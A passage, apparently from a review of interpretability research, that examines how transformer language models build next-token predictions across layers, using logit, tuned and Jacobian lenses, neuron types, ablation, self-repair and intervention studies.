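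Suppose a sentence mentions a *bank* and some boats. A middle layer could add the information that this is a river bank while the most likely next token remains *and*. Direct logit attribution might show almost no effect from that layer on any word, although a later layer could use the information to raise the logits of *water* and *shore*. The middle layer would have contributed meaning to the prediction without directly shifting the logits of a category of words.

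However, the flat readings may understate how much has happened. The logit lens is unreliable in the lower layers of some models, where the tuned lens finds better predictions. KL divergence, like a list of the top ten predictions, could also miss a small rise in the probabilities of many words related to rivers. Even when a probe accurately recovers information, that doesn't show that the model uses it.

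Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found evidence that later layers do use what the first half adds. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is far larger than the models of interest here. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates substantially, and much more than skipping one in the second half did, although both affected the current prediction about equally.

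Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had little effect, except for a few at the very top. The late layers therefore seem to work mostly on predicting the next token, while the earlier layers produce information that the model reuses at later tokens. This fits the proposed boundary between the second and third stages. However, the main results come from only ten maths problems, and the measurements are the largest change across tokens and prompts, so the typical effect may be smaller.

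### Prediction and suppression neurons

The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the middle of the network. Many neurons now push towards likely next tokens, and their combined effect produces the prediction. To find such neurons, Lad and colleagues used a method from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024).

The method measures how the token scores of a neuron's value vector are distributed over the whole vocabulary, instead of examining only the top-scoring tokens. It uses kurtosis to find neurons with a few extreme scores, and skew to show whether those scores are mostly high or low.

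| Type of neuron | Effect on logits | Shape of the scores | Example from GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, positive skew | Years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of tokens | High kurtosis, negative skew | Tokens with an opening parenthesis |
| Partition | Raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the other | High variance | Tokens that begin with a space, against those that don't |

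Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. These clear category-level effects rest on scores for the whole vocabulary, whereas Geva and colleagues' annotation study used lists of 30 tokens. A suppression neuron leaves most tokens' scores nearly unchanged, so it lowers its set of tokens relative to almost the entire vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress concepts, which corrects the earlier emphasis on promotion.

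But the categories in these examples depend on spelling, grammar or number more than on sentiment or theme. This may be partly because Gurnee and colleagues searched using automatic token labels for properties such as capital letters, digits and part of speech, and themes are harder to label automatically.

The number of prediction neurons in a layer also reveals little about how broad their effects are. A vector that raises a share p of the vocabulary by the same amount, and leaves the rest unchanged, has a kurtosis of

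1 / (p · (1 − p)) − 3

If a neuron raises the logits of a fraction p of the vocabulary equally and leaves the rest unchanged, the kurtosis of its effects is above 10 whenever p is below about 8%. Gurnee and colleagues used 10 as a cut-off in part of their analysis. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a neuron would pass whether it raised one token or 4,000. A layer full of prediction neurons could therefore be acting on categories, on single tokens or on both.

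The pattern across depth is more consistent. Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium that started from different random weights, prediction neurons became more common after the halfway point, and suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the end. Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the model, and that the logit-lens reading started to approach the final prediction as these neurons appeared.

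Attention and all the other neurons also change with depth, so the correlation between the two curves doesn't prove that these neurons cause the progress. The share of these neurons also varies widely between model families. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of a layer's neurons can be prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

To test whether the neurons work as a group, Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in *-ing*. Probes on groups of neurons predicted this better than probes on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

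This fits the idea of many partial votes, which would explain why a middle layer can be removed with little harm. The evidence isn't strong, though, because a probe that can use more neurons will usually do at least as well. The comparison with the model is also uneven if the model had to choose among its whole vocabulary while the probe had only two options. The *-ing* neurons do jointly promote a large group of words, but those words share an ending and can differ in sentiment, as *singing* and *drowning* do.

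### Does the last stage select single tokens?

Lad and colleagues call the fourth stage residual sharpening. They argue that in the last few layers, the model turns semantic representations into specific next-token predictions as it removes features it no longer needs. In these layers, suppression neurons are most common and the feed-forward parts add their largest vectors to the residual stream.

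Suppression neurons may have a less specific effect than choosing a token. If one lowers the logits of all years by 1, the gap between *1970* and *1969* stays the same, but years as a group become less likely. This is a category-level shift in the late layers, where, on this account, the model chooses a specific token. Several such shifts could still combine to single out one token, as the contributions to the digit 9 did in Gemma-2B. Testing this would require measuring how the late layers change the gaps between tokens in the same category, which neither the neuron counts nor the deletions measure.

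In some Pythia models, the readings became less certain in the final layers, so the late updates flattened the distribution rather than sharpening it. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. They suggest that these neurons respond when a year, for example, is plausible but not certain, and keep the model from being overconfident. If so, the last layers could improve the probabilities without selecting a different word.

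### When later layers compensate

All four stages rest partly on the assumption that the damage from deleting a layer reflects what the layer normally does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* why this assumption can fail. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit with the total effect of ablating the layer, which they did by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

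For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer increased its contribution. They called this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

Late feed-forward parts produced a similar result in a different way. They normally lowered the logit of the leading token, but lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted the token was deleted. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and a later feed-forward part responds by subtracting 1. Deleting the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. The deletion therefore understates the attention layer's direct contribution by half, even though no backup has taken over.

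The 70% repair that Heimersheim and Nanda attribute to backups comes from both responses together, in the middle layers. Compensation was strongest in these layers, where Lad and colleagues found that deletions do little harm. A mild effect from deleting a middle layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer contributes little. Dropout can't be the only reason for this robustness, because the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

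Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in smaller models and on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time across a million tokens. If a head contributed 0.5 to the correct token's logit and replacing its output lowered the logit by only 0.2, they counted the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so replacing the head's output raised the correct token's logit.

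Perhaps 30% of this repair came from the final normalisation rather than from any later layer, because removing a head usually lowers the divisor s. In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 15, a rival has 14, and the head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and nothing to the rival's. If the smaller divisor raises all remaining logits by 2%, the correct token falls to 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. But the rival rises to 14.28, so the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.51, almost the same as the 0.5 that would remain without the rescaling. This kind of repair can therefore restore much of one token's logit while hardly affecting the choice between two tokens.

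Replacing an output with zeros can make the rescaling worse. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a helpful head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could change in response, sometimes raised the correct token's logit. Lad and colleagues also used zeros, so that their deletions would match their swaps.

### When a deletion breaks the layers above

Deleting a layer can also exaggerate its contribution, because later layers may produce something useless or harmful when their input is unfamiliar. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. Zeroing the layer's output makes it more likely, since this also removes the layer's average update, which later layers can rely on.

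In the Chinchilla model, ablating early layers had a large total effect, but those layers had almost no direct effect on the top predicted token. The collapse after deleting the first layer therefore shows that later layers depend on it, but not that it directly makes any word or group of words more likely.

Which layers appear redundant can also depend on the kind of swap. *No Free Swap* (2026) compared replacing one layer with another and interchanging the two layers, in Pythia-1.4B and the larger Qwen3-8B. Removing the layers chosen by replacement scores consistently left a worse model than removing those chosen by the other output-based methods. In Qwen3-8B, removing a single middle layer chosen by interchange raised perplexity only from 12.09 to 12.42.

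### The stages in the smallest models

Lad and colleagues included GPT-2 Small, but its 12 layers leave little room for four stages. They also say that the boundaries between stages are blurred and that stages can overlap. Some results from earlier sections fit the order they propose. In GPT-2 Small, neurons in layers 3 to 6 help process negation, and heads in layers 8 to 11 carry sentiment to the position where the model predicts the next word.

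Other results fit less well. Gibson found hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small that respond to words across a long passage, so the first stage does more than combine nearby tokens, and at least some information about theme is available from the start. Busigin and Pinter's test doesn't settle this, because the narrowest model they used has a stream 1,024 numbers wide, compared with 768 in GPT-2 Small. If joining word pieces also took 5 to 10 layers in GPT-2 Small, it would occupy much of the network and overlap with the later stages.

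For models with fewer than 100 million parameters, there is more evidence about sensitivity to deletion than about the stages themselves. In Pather's six-block character model, removing the first block's feed-forward output did by far the most damage, and removing the fourth block's did the least. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein sequence models, found that even with 35 million parameters, skipping early layers disturbed later ones more than skipping late layers did. The difference generally grew with model size.

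Very small networks therefore also have a vulnerable first layer and a tolerant middle. Pather's model uses only characters and the protein models don't use words, so the same pattern of damage can occur without a stage that turns the meaning of a text into its next word.

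## Where the state turns from the context to the next token

At each position, the residual stream starts as the vector of the current token and has to end as a vector that predicts the next one. These two tokens are rarely alike. Hu also linked all pairs of tokens whose input embeddings point in similar directions. In the text that the six models generated, only 0.07% to 9.1% of consecutive token pairs were linked, depending on the model. This standard is strict, since at least a quarter of the links joined variants of the same string, such as with and without a capital letter. Still, the low rates suggest that the state usually has to change direction as it passes through the layers.

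If the state turns from the context to the next token at a single depth, that depth might separate the layers that process the context from those that choose a token. Three studies from 2026 tried to locate this change, each defining it differently.

An older study of a small model suggests that the state may not turn to the next token at any single depth. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a six-layer language model with a stream 512 numbers wide. They sorted the states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters at each layer, then measured how much information a state's cluster carries about the current token and about the next one. Information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose.

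Voita and colleagues also point out that a state has to both predict the next token and provide information to attention at later positions, so it may need to keep information that is useless for its own prediction. When they trained the same architecture to fill in masked words, information about the current token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. The pattern therefore depends on what the model has to predict.

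### Alignment with the current and the next token

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for where the state in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, turns from the context to the next token. They applied the plain logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At each layer, they counted how often the lens's top five tokens included the current token, and how often they included the token that came next in the text.

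They also measured the cosine similarity between the state and the embeddings of both tokens, and located the state along the line between the two embeddings. With h for the state, c for the embedding of the current token and t for that of the next token,

position on the line = (h − c) · (t − c) / |t − c|²

This value is 0 at the current token and 1 at the next. Lys and colleagues use these measures to place the change at around layer 17, or 65% of the way through the model. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar change at different depths.

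Intermediate values on this line are ambiguous. If the two embeddings have the same length, a state unrelated to both tokens gets a value of 0.5, just like a state halfway between them. A gradual rise from 0 to 1 could therefore mean that the state mixes the two tokens or that it resembles neither for many layers.

In one passage about the Fourier transform, the top reading at the word *its* was *its* up to layer 9, then mostly programming terms and misspelled fragments, and *constituent* (the correct next word) from layer 18. At *musical*, the reading was still *musical* at layer 20 and then changed directly to *instrument*. The meaningless stretch at *its* may be due more to the plain lens than to the model, since a tuned lens often shows predictions where the plain one doesn't.

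The word after *musical* in the text was *chord*, so *instrument* was a reasonable prediction but not a match. Comparing the readings with the text instead of with the model's final choice lowers the match rate in the late layers and can make the change appear later than it is.

At *into*, the top readings were *individual* and *separate* in layers 18 to 20, and *its* in the later layers. The model seems to have represented the idea of splitting something into parts before it selected a word that fits the grammar. That would be a category-level contribution, but the evidence is a few top readings at one position.

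### Weakening the stream in a 12-layer model

Lys and colleagues suspected that what remains of the current token gets in the way of the prediction. To test this, they trained models in the style of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 150 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens. In each model, they weakened the stream at one layer by multiplying it by a number α below 1:

stream after the layer = α · (stream before the layer) + layer update

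Only weakening the stream at the first layer consistently improved predictions, though one might expect weakening it near layer 8 to help most if the change occurred at 65% of the depth in these models too. A model left to learn where to weaken the stream did so at the last layer, and its scores on four text collections were 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the baseline's.

The first-layer result is easier to interpret because the stream there contains only the embedding, so α weakens only the current token and its position. This fits nostalgebraist's observation that the current token drops out of GPT-2's top readings after one layer. At the last layer, α also weakens everything the 11 layers below have added, so the benefit may have nothing to do with the current token.

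### Changing the month in the prompt or at the answer

A state can resemble a token without having any effect on the output. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) therefore used interventions on versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main task has 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is". They took whichever of the 12 months had the highest logit as the model's answer, which was correct for 95% of prompts in Llama, 85% in Mistral and 70% in Qwen.

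They tried two kinds of edit at each layer:

- An input edit changes the state at a word in the prompt. To turn *March* into *June*, they subtract the average state at *March* from the average state at *June* and add the difference to the state at *March*. The answer should move from *May* to *August*.
- An output edit changes the state at the last token. They average the last-token states of all prompts that the model answers with *August*, subtract the average for *May*, and add the difference.

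The effect is the change in the new answer's logit minus the change in the old answer's logit. Input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and output edits in the last third. This held whether the input edit changed the month or the interval, and for similar tasks about days of the week and hours of the clock. Haim and McNamee define the change point as the layer where the effects of the two kinds of edit are closest. With a slightly different criterion, the estimates for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

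They describe this as a sharp transition from processing the context to forming the prediction. However, the two edits act at different positions, so the transition could simply mark when information moves from one to the other. Editing the state at *March* can affect the answer only until attention has copied the month to the end of the prompt, regardless of what the state at *March* still represents after that. Before the month is copied, the last token's state contains little information about the answer, so the averages for *May* and *August* are almost the same and the output edit adds almost nothing.

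A few attention heads at similar depths could therefore produce a sharp transition, even if no single state turned abruptly from one token to another. This may happen with sentiment in GPT-2 Small, because the heads that Tigges and colleagues found carrying sentiment to the final position are in layers 8 to 11, the last third of the model.

### Direction and length

Haim and McNamee also asked whether a state's direction or its length determines the predicted token. They took 1,000 Wikipedia passages and compared the states at the fourth token from the end, which differs between passages. For each pair of passages, they measured the angle and straight-line distance between the states, and how much the next-token predictions differed.

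In early layers, the angle between two states was unrelated to the difference in their predictions. In the last third of the layers, states at smaller angles tended to give more similar predictions. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the lengths of the states, showed no such pattern. Shuffling the words made the relationship with the angle inconsistent.

Haim and McNamee then repeated the edits on the months task, replacing either only the direction of a state or only its length. Changing the direction at the last token shifted the answer when the edit was made in the last third of the layers. Changing the direction at words in the prompt had little effect at any depth, and changing the length had no systematic effect anywhere. They conclude that in late layers the direction encodes which token comes next, while the length carries information largely unrelated to the prediction.

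Part of this follows from the final normalisation, which leaves only the state's direction to affect the logits at the top of the model. Haim and McNamee suggest that the state's length controls how concentrated the probabilities are, but their formula omits the final normalisation, which would remove that effect too. The pattern also holds some way below the top, and this is the informative part of the finding because length could still matter there, since an update of a given size turns a short vector more than a long one.

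The weak effect of replacing directions in the prompt is harder to explain. The interval comes before the month, and the words before the interval are always the same. Because the model can't look ahead, its state at *Two* is identical in all 12 prompts that contain *Two*. Adding the average difference between *Five* and *Two* to that state therefore produces exactly the state for *Five*. Replacing only the direction produces a vector with the direction of *Five* and the length of *Two*. Unless the lengths for different number words vary greatly, the two edits should work almost equally well, yet only adding the difference had a large effect in early layers. This makes the result doubtful evidence that direction matters only in late layers.

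Like Nguyễn's comparison of capital cities, the months task can't detect a shift towards the whole category, because all the candidates belong to it. An edit towards *August* might also raise *July* and *September* without affecting the result, since the measure covers only the old and new answers. The comparison of angles has a similar limitation, because its measure of the difference between two predictions treats near-synonyms like any other pair of tokens.

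### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, examined which directions in the stream a tuned lens uses to read the prediction. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote each lens's affine map as h + A·h + b, where h is the state and A·h + b is the lens's correction to it. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in h to which the matrix A responds most strongly. They call the space spanned by the strongest of these directions the readout subspace. They tried subspace sizes from 1% to 50% of the stream's width and based their main results on 5%, 10% and 15%.

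They compared the subspaces of two neighbouring layers using principal angles, which pair each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other. For example, two planes that cross at 60 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The similarity score is the average cosine, here (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Identical subspaces score 1 and subspaces at right angles score 0, but two random subspaces that each have 15% of the stream's dimensions would score about one third.

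In all eight models, the similarity between neighbouring layers rose, stayed nearly level and then fell. Lombardo and colleagues divided this curve into three named phases.

| | Seeding | Hoisting | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of depth | 19.8% | 59.0% | 21.2% |
| Similarity of neighbouring subspaces | Rises | Nearly level | Falls |
| Dimensions that the states fill | Increase to a peak | Stable | Roughly stable |
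| Layer updates | Add new directions | Cover the most directions | Up to 10 times as long, in fewer directions |
| Tuned lens ranks the final token first | Up to about 35% | Up to about 56% | Higher still |
| Plain lens ranks the final token first | About 1% | 3–10% | 30–50% |

One interpretation is that the seeding phase adds several candidate tokens in overlapping directions, the hoisting phase gradually raises one candidate above the others, and the convergence phase converts that candidate into a form that the unembedding can decode. In both the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 model families, feed-forward parts make larger updates than attention in the convergence phase. In the seeding phase, this is clearly true only of Qwen2.5, as the two kinds of update are closer in size in OLMo2.

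The large gap between the lenses supports the idea that much of the prediction exists before the plain lens can detect it. The phases are less certain, because the method always finds two boundaries. It splits the curve at the middle and, in each half, picks the point farthest from a straight line joining that half's ends. A parabola, which has no phases, would give shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, not far from the reported averages.

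Comparing models with different numbers of layers gives better evidence. Each extra layer lengthened the hoisting phase by 0.89 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.62 in OLMo2, but the seeding phase by only 0.11 and 0.26. The convergence phase barely grew. In a featureless arch, all three phases would grow in proportion to depth. These slopes come from only eight models, but they suggest that deeper models mainly use their additional layers to select among candidates.

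The calculation also doesn't fully justify the name "readout subspace", because A contains only the correction that the lens has to make. Information already in the right form needs no correction, so A can be small where the prediction is easiest to read. The subspace may therefore change in the convergence phase partly because there is less left to correct.

Early successes of the tuned lens also don't require the layers to have built up a set of candidates. After layer 1, the lens ranks the final token first at about 20% of positions according to one part of the paper, and at 28% to 33% according to another. Some of these are presumably predictions from the current token alone, which even a model with no layers can make.

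Lombardo and colleagues also report that, after layer 1, the final token was among the top five about twice as often as it ranked first, and that this ratio fell steadily with depth. They take this as a sign that the model is narrowing down its candidates, but neither the ratio nor entropy shows whether those candidates share a meaning.

### The depths on a common scale

The table expresses the depths as fractions of the stack and includes Hu's settling layers for comparison.

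| Study | Models | What marks the change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | State aligns more with the next token than with the current one | About 65% |
| Haim and McNamee | Three models, 7–8B | Output edits overtake input edits | About 67% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight models, 1–32B | Neighbouring readout subspaces become less similar | 79% on average |
| Hu | Six models, 7–21B | Top reading of the plain lens stops changing | Last quarter for most tokens, in five models |

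The close agreement between 65% and 67% is partly a coincidence, because Lys and colleagues followed the state at one position, whereas Haim and McNamee compared the effects of edits at different positions. A model could move information to the last token at two-thirds of its depth and turn it into a next-token prediction several layers later.

Lombardo and colleagues' results agree with the plain-lens readings. In the Fourier passage, Lys and colleagues found that the readings mostly matched the current token up to layer 6 (23% of the depth) and the next token or a related word from layer 21 (81%). These depths are close to the average phase boundaries of 20% and 79%. This agreement is easier to explain, because both methods depend on how well the state fits the unembedding's coordinates. The later boundary may therefore mark a change in how the model represents the prediction more than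 the point where it decides on a token.

Some of this evidence comes from small models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, and the 12-layer models in the weakening experiment. All the interventions on months, days and hours used larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a partial exception to the three phases because its states filled about 80 fewer dimensions in the hoisting phase. Lombardo and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity.

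A 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 Small may not have room for all three phases. At the average proportions, a 36-layer model would have about 7 layers of seeding, 21 of hoisting and 8 of convergence. Removing 24 of these layers at the Qwen2.5 rate would leave no hoisting phase, while removing them at the OLMo2 rate would leave about 6 layers of hoisting.

Model family can matter as much as depth. OPT-125M and GPT-2 both have 12 layers, but only in OPT-125M does the current token often stay ranked first for more than half of them. A single percentage for all models is also imprecise with so few layers, since 65% and 79% of the depth are less than two layers apart.

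### What a late token code implies about earlier layers

Early layers contain specific information about the input, even if the next token's identity appears only in late layers. In the months task, changing *March* to *June* in the first two-thirds of the model changes the answer, so those layers depend on exactly which month the prompt names. The late appearance of the next token therefore doesn't imply that earlier layers work only with meanings. Early layers also do work that neither chooses a token nor favors a category, such as joining word pieces or carrying information between positions.

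To test whether meaning emerges before the specific word, one could take contexts in which the model finally predicts *wonderful* and measure, after each layer, how far its logit is above that of *awful* and above that of *great*. If the earlier layers favour positive words as a group, the lead over *awful* should grow well before the lead over *great*. Otherwise, both leads should stay small until the late layers and then grow together. In both cases, the specific token would emerge late.

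## Measuring effects that pass through later layers

An early layer may supply the sentiment that later puts *wonderful* ahead of *awful*, even if *wonderful* has no lead right after that layer. The direct effect of a layer's update on the logits comes from the part that reaches the unembedding unchanged through the residual stream, and direct logit attribution measures this effect. The update also has an indirect effect, because it changes what later layers add. Ablation and patching include both effects, but they require a new run of the model for every change. Another approach replaces the later layers with a matrix that estimates the combined effect.

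### A layer that writes for the next one

In an invented example, the residual stream has only two coordinates. The unembedding reads the first one as the logit of *wonderful* and ignores the second, which holds sentiment. One more layer follows, and it adds twice the second coordinate to the first:

(a, b) → (a + 2b, b)

Suppose the state before this layer is (0, 1). The logit lens reads the first coordinate and gives 0. The last layer then turns the state into (2, 1), so the model's actual logit is 2.

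A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If a rises by 0.01, the first output rises by 0.01 and the second stays the same. If b rises by 0.01, the first output rises by 0.02 and the second by 0.01. Dividing these changes by 0.01 gives the table:

| | Per unit of a | Per unit of b |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | 2 |
| Second output | 0 | 1 |

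Multiplying this Jacobian by the state (0, 1) gives (1×0 + 2×1, 0×0 + 1×1) = (2, 1). The reading is therefore 2, as it should be.

Because a layer adds its output to the stream, its Jacobian is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged) plus a matrix for what the layer adds. The identity matrix gives the direct effect, here 0, and the second matrix gives the indirect effect, here 2. The Jacobian for several later layers is the product of their individual Jacobians, so it also includes effects that pass through more than one of those layers.

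### Averaging over a thousand texts

Real layers aren't linear, so their Jacobian changes with the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses one average Jacobian for each layer:

Jacobian lens logits after layer l = U · Norm(Jₗ · xₗ)

With the identity matrix as Jₗ, this is the logit lens, which assumes that the remaining layers leave the state as it is.

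To estimate Jₗ, they ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They used backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients in training, to find how a small change in the state at one position affects the final state at that position and all later ones, then averaged the results over positions and texts. This takes one backward pass per text for every coordinate of the stream, but it has to be done only once per model. A lens estimated from only ten texts was still better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding known intermediate concepts.

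The lens's average includes later positions as well as the next token, so a word can rank highly when the model tends to use it several tokens later. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the sensitivities behind the average are very uneven, and the readings favour tokens that come soon.

Averaging can also hide an effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose the last layer in the two-coordinate example adds 2b in half of all contexts and subtracts 2b in the other half, where the sentence contains a negation. The average is then the identity matrix and the reading is 0, although sentiment changes the logit by 2 in every context.

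Averaging can also make a token-level effect look category-level. Suppose positive sentiment raises only *happy* by 2 in texts about people and only *good* by 2 in texts about products. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the average raises both words by 1. The lens would then list two positive words, although no single prediction favoured positive words as a group. To rule this out, one could apply each text's Jacobian to a layer's update and calculate the share of variation between categories for each text before averaging.

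### Concepts between the prompt and the answer

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are large commercial models, so the results serve only as a comparison for small models. The paper leaves open whether smaller models have a similar set of readable concepts.

The main test used six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a concept that is in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. The Jacobian lens found this concept most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at matching the model's own next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

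On one prompt with the answer *red*, the Jacobian lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*, while the tuned lens gave *red* from 38% of the depth onward. This supports the earlier concern that a tuned lens can predict the answer before the layers have computed it. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed vector bₗ, which is the same for every text.

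Interventions showed that the model uses some of these concepts. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gave *spider* in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the state's components along the directions for *spider* and *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Haiku and 70% for Sonnet and Opus.

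The same direction can lead to different words in different prompts. Swapping the *France* direction for the *China* direction changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. An update along a country's direction identifies that country, and later layers produce the word that answers the question, so the update doesn't have to favour any fixed group of tokens.

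Some readings look more like categories. After a list containing only the word *shark*, the readings included *whale*, *fish*, *swimming* and *ocean*. When Sonnet had to think about citrus fruit while copying an unrelated sentence, *fruit* appeared before *orange*. These are good signs that the state holds a theme. In the copying task, however, the model was about to output the next part of the sentence, so neither *fruit* nor *orange* described an immediate shift in its prediction.

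Readings of this kind occurred between about 38% and 92% of the depth. In earlier layers, the lens produced mostly noise, either because the state held nothing the model could put into words or because the average Jacobian works poorly so far from the final layer. In later layers, the readings switched to the next token. This switch came later than the changes at 65% to 79% in the previous section, but a lens that includes effects on later tokens would be expected to show the next token later.

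### What ordinary predictions depend on

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested how much ordinary text prediction depends on these concepts by removing the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at every position in a band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the band was widest, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that changed more tended to depend on the wider context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the historical setting of a speech. In those cases, the model still gave a plausible word, but one that fitted the context less closely.

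This suggests that themes influence some next-token predictions through the directions that the lens finds, while many predictions don't depend on those directions. But the researchers left alone the directions for the ten most likely output tokens, so the experiment can't show how much those directions matter. Sentiment classification was almost unaffected, even with the widest band. The model may store sentiment along other directions, or it may need only a rough trace of it to classify correctly.

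The lens can also show a theme when the prediction doesn't depend on that representation of it. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, *Spanish* appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping it for *French* changed the answer when the task was to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that makes Spanish words in general more likely must therefore have reached the output by a route that the swap didn't affect.

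### Two kinds of direction in Gemma-3-4B

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the two lenses on a much smaller model, the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B, using questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with *Austin*. The model correctly answered 25 questions about US cities. In the median case, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words at the city's position from layer 7, and the logit lens did so only from layer 22. Neither lens ever ranked a wrong state in its top five.

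Swapping the *Texas* direction for the *California* direction at *Dallas* changed the answer to *Sacramento*. Such swaps worked for 92% of 40 pairs with directions from the Jacobian lens and 38% with directions from the logit lens, while random edits never worked. Some of the gap between the lenses could come from smaller edits with the logit lens, because the size of a swap depends on how strongly the state points along the old word's direction.

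*Texas* was also readable at the last position from layer 23, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of cases. In the Dallas example, the model answered *California* instead. Thus *Texas* seems to have been a candidate for the next word at the last position, whereas later layers used it as information at *Dallas*.

The pattern reversed when Zahedi and colleagues tried to set the output directly by pushing the last position towards a chosen word. The logit lens's direction made that word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onward, depending on the task. The Jacobian lens's direction did so only from layers 22 to 30. This counts against the view in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that logit-lens directions are of little use for interventions, since they work well when the aim is a direct effect on one token.

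The Jacobian directions failed even though a small step along one should, averaged over contexts and positions, raise the chosen word's logit more than an equally long step in any other direction. But that average includes effects on later positions, which don't matter for the immediate answer. The push was also as long as the state itself, and a Jacobian describes only small changes.

Large changes can have quite different effects from small ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gradually blended the input embedding of one country into that of another. In Sonnet's early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, the state stayed close to the one for the first country until the blend reached a threshold, then switched to the one for the second. A Jacobian calculated far from that threshold would show almost no effect from changing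 the blend, even though fully replacing the first country with the second changes the state.

Zahedi and colleagues also found words that the Jacobian lens couldn't read in time. In tasks that asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, swaps with either lens worked in at most 7% of cases. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked in 80% to 88% of cases, so the state did contain the needed information. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower in the lens at their own position, with rank correlations of 0.45 for opposites and 0.71 for translation. They attribute this to averaging, because a word with many senses, such as *flat* with 24, has different effects in different contexts.

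That could be a problem for studying sentiment, since common adjectives such as *cold* or *fine* have several senses, some of them neutral. A lens that averages over those senses could miss a sentiment that is clear from the context.

A small pilot on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3, using countries and their capitals, found the same contrast. Swaps succeeded in 90% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 23% with the logit lens. Pushes worked from layer 6 of 26 with the logit lens, but only from layer 21 with the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens doesn't work equally well on every small model, though, and in the GPT-2 replication mentioned earlier it produced generic filler words.

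### Reading what fine-tuning adds

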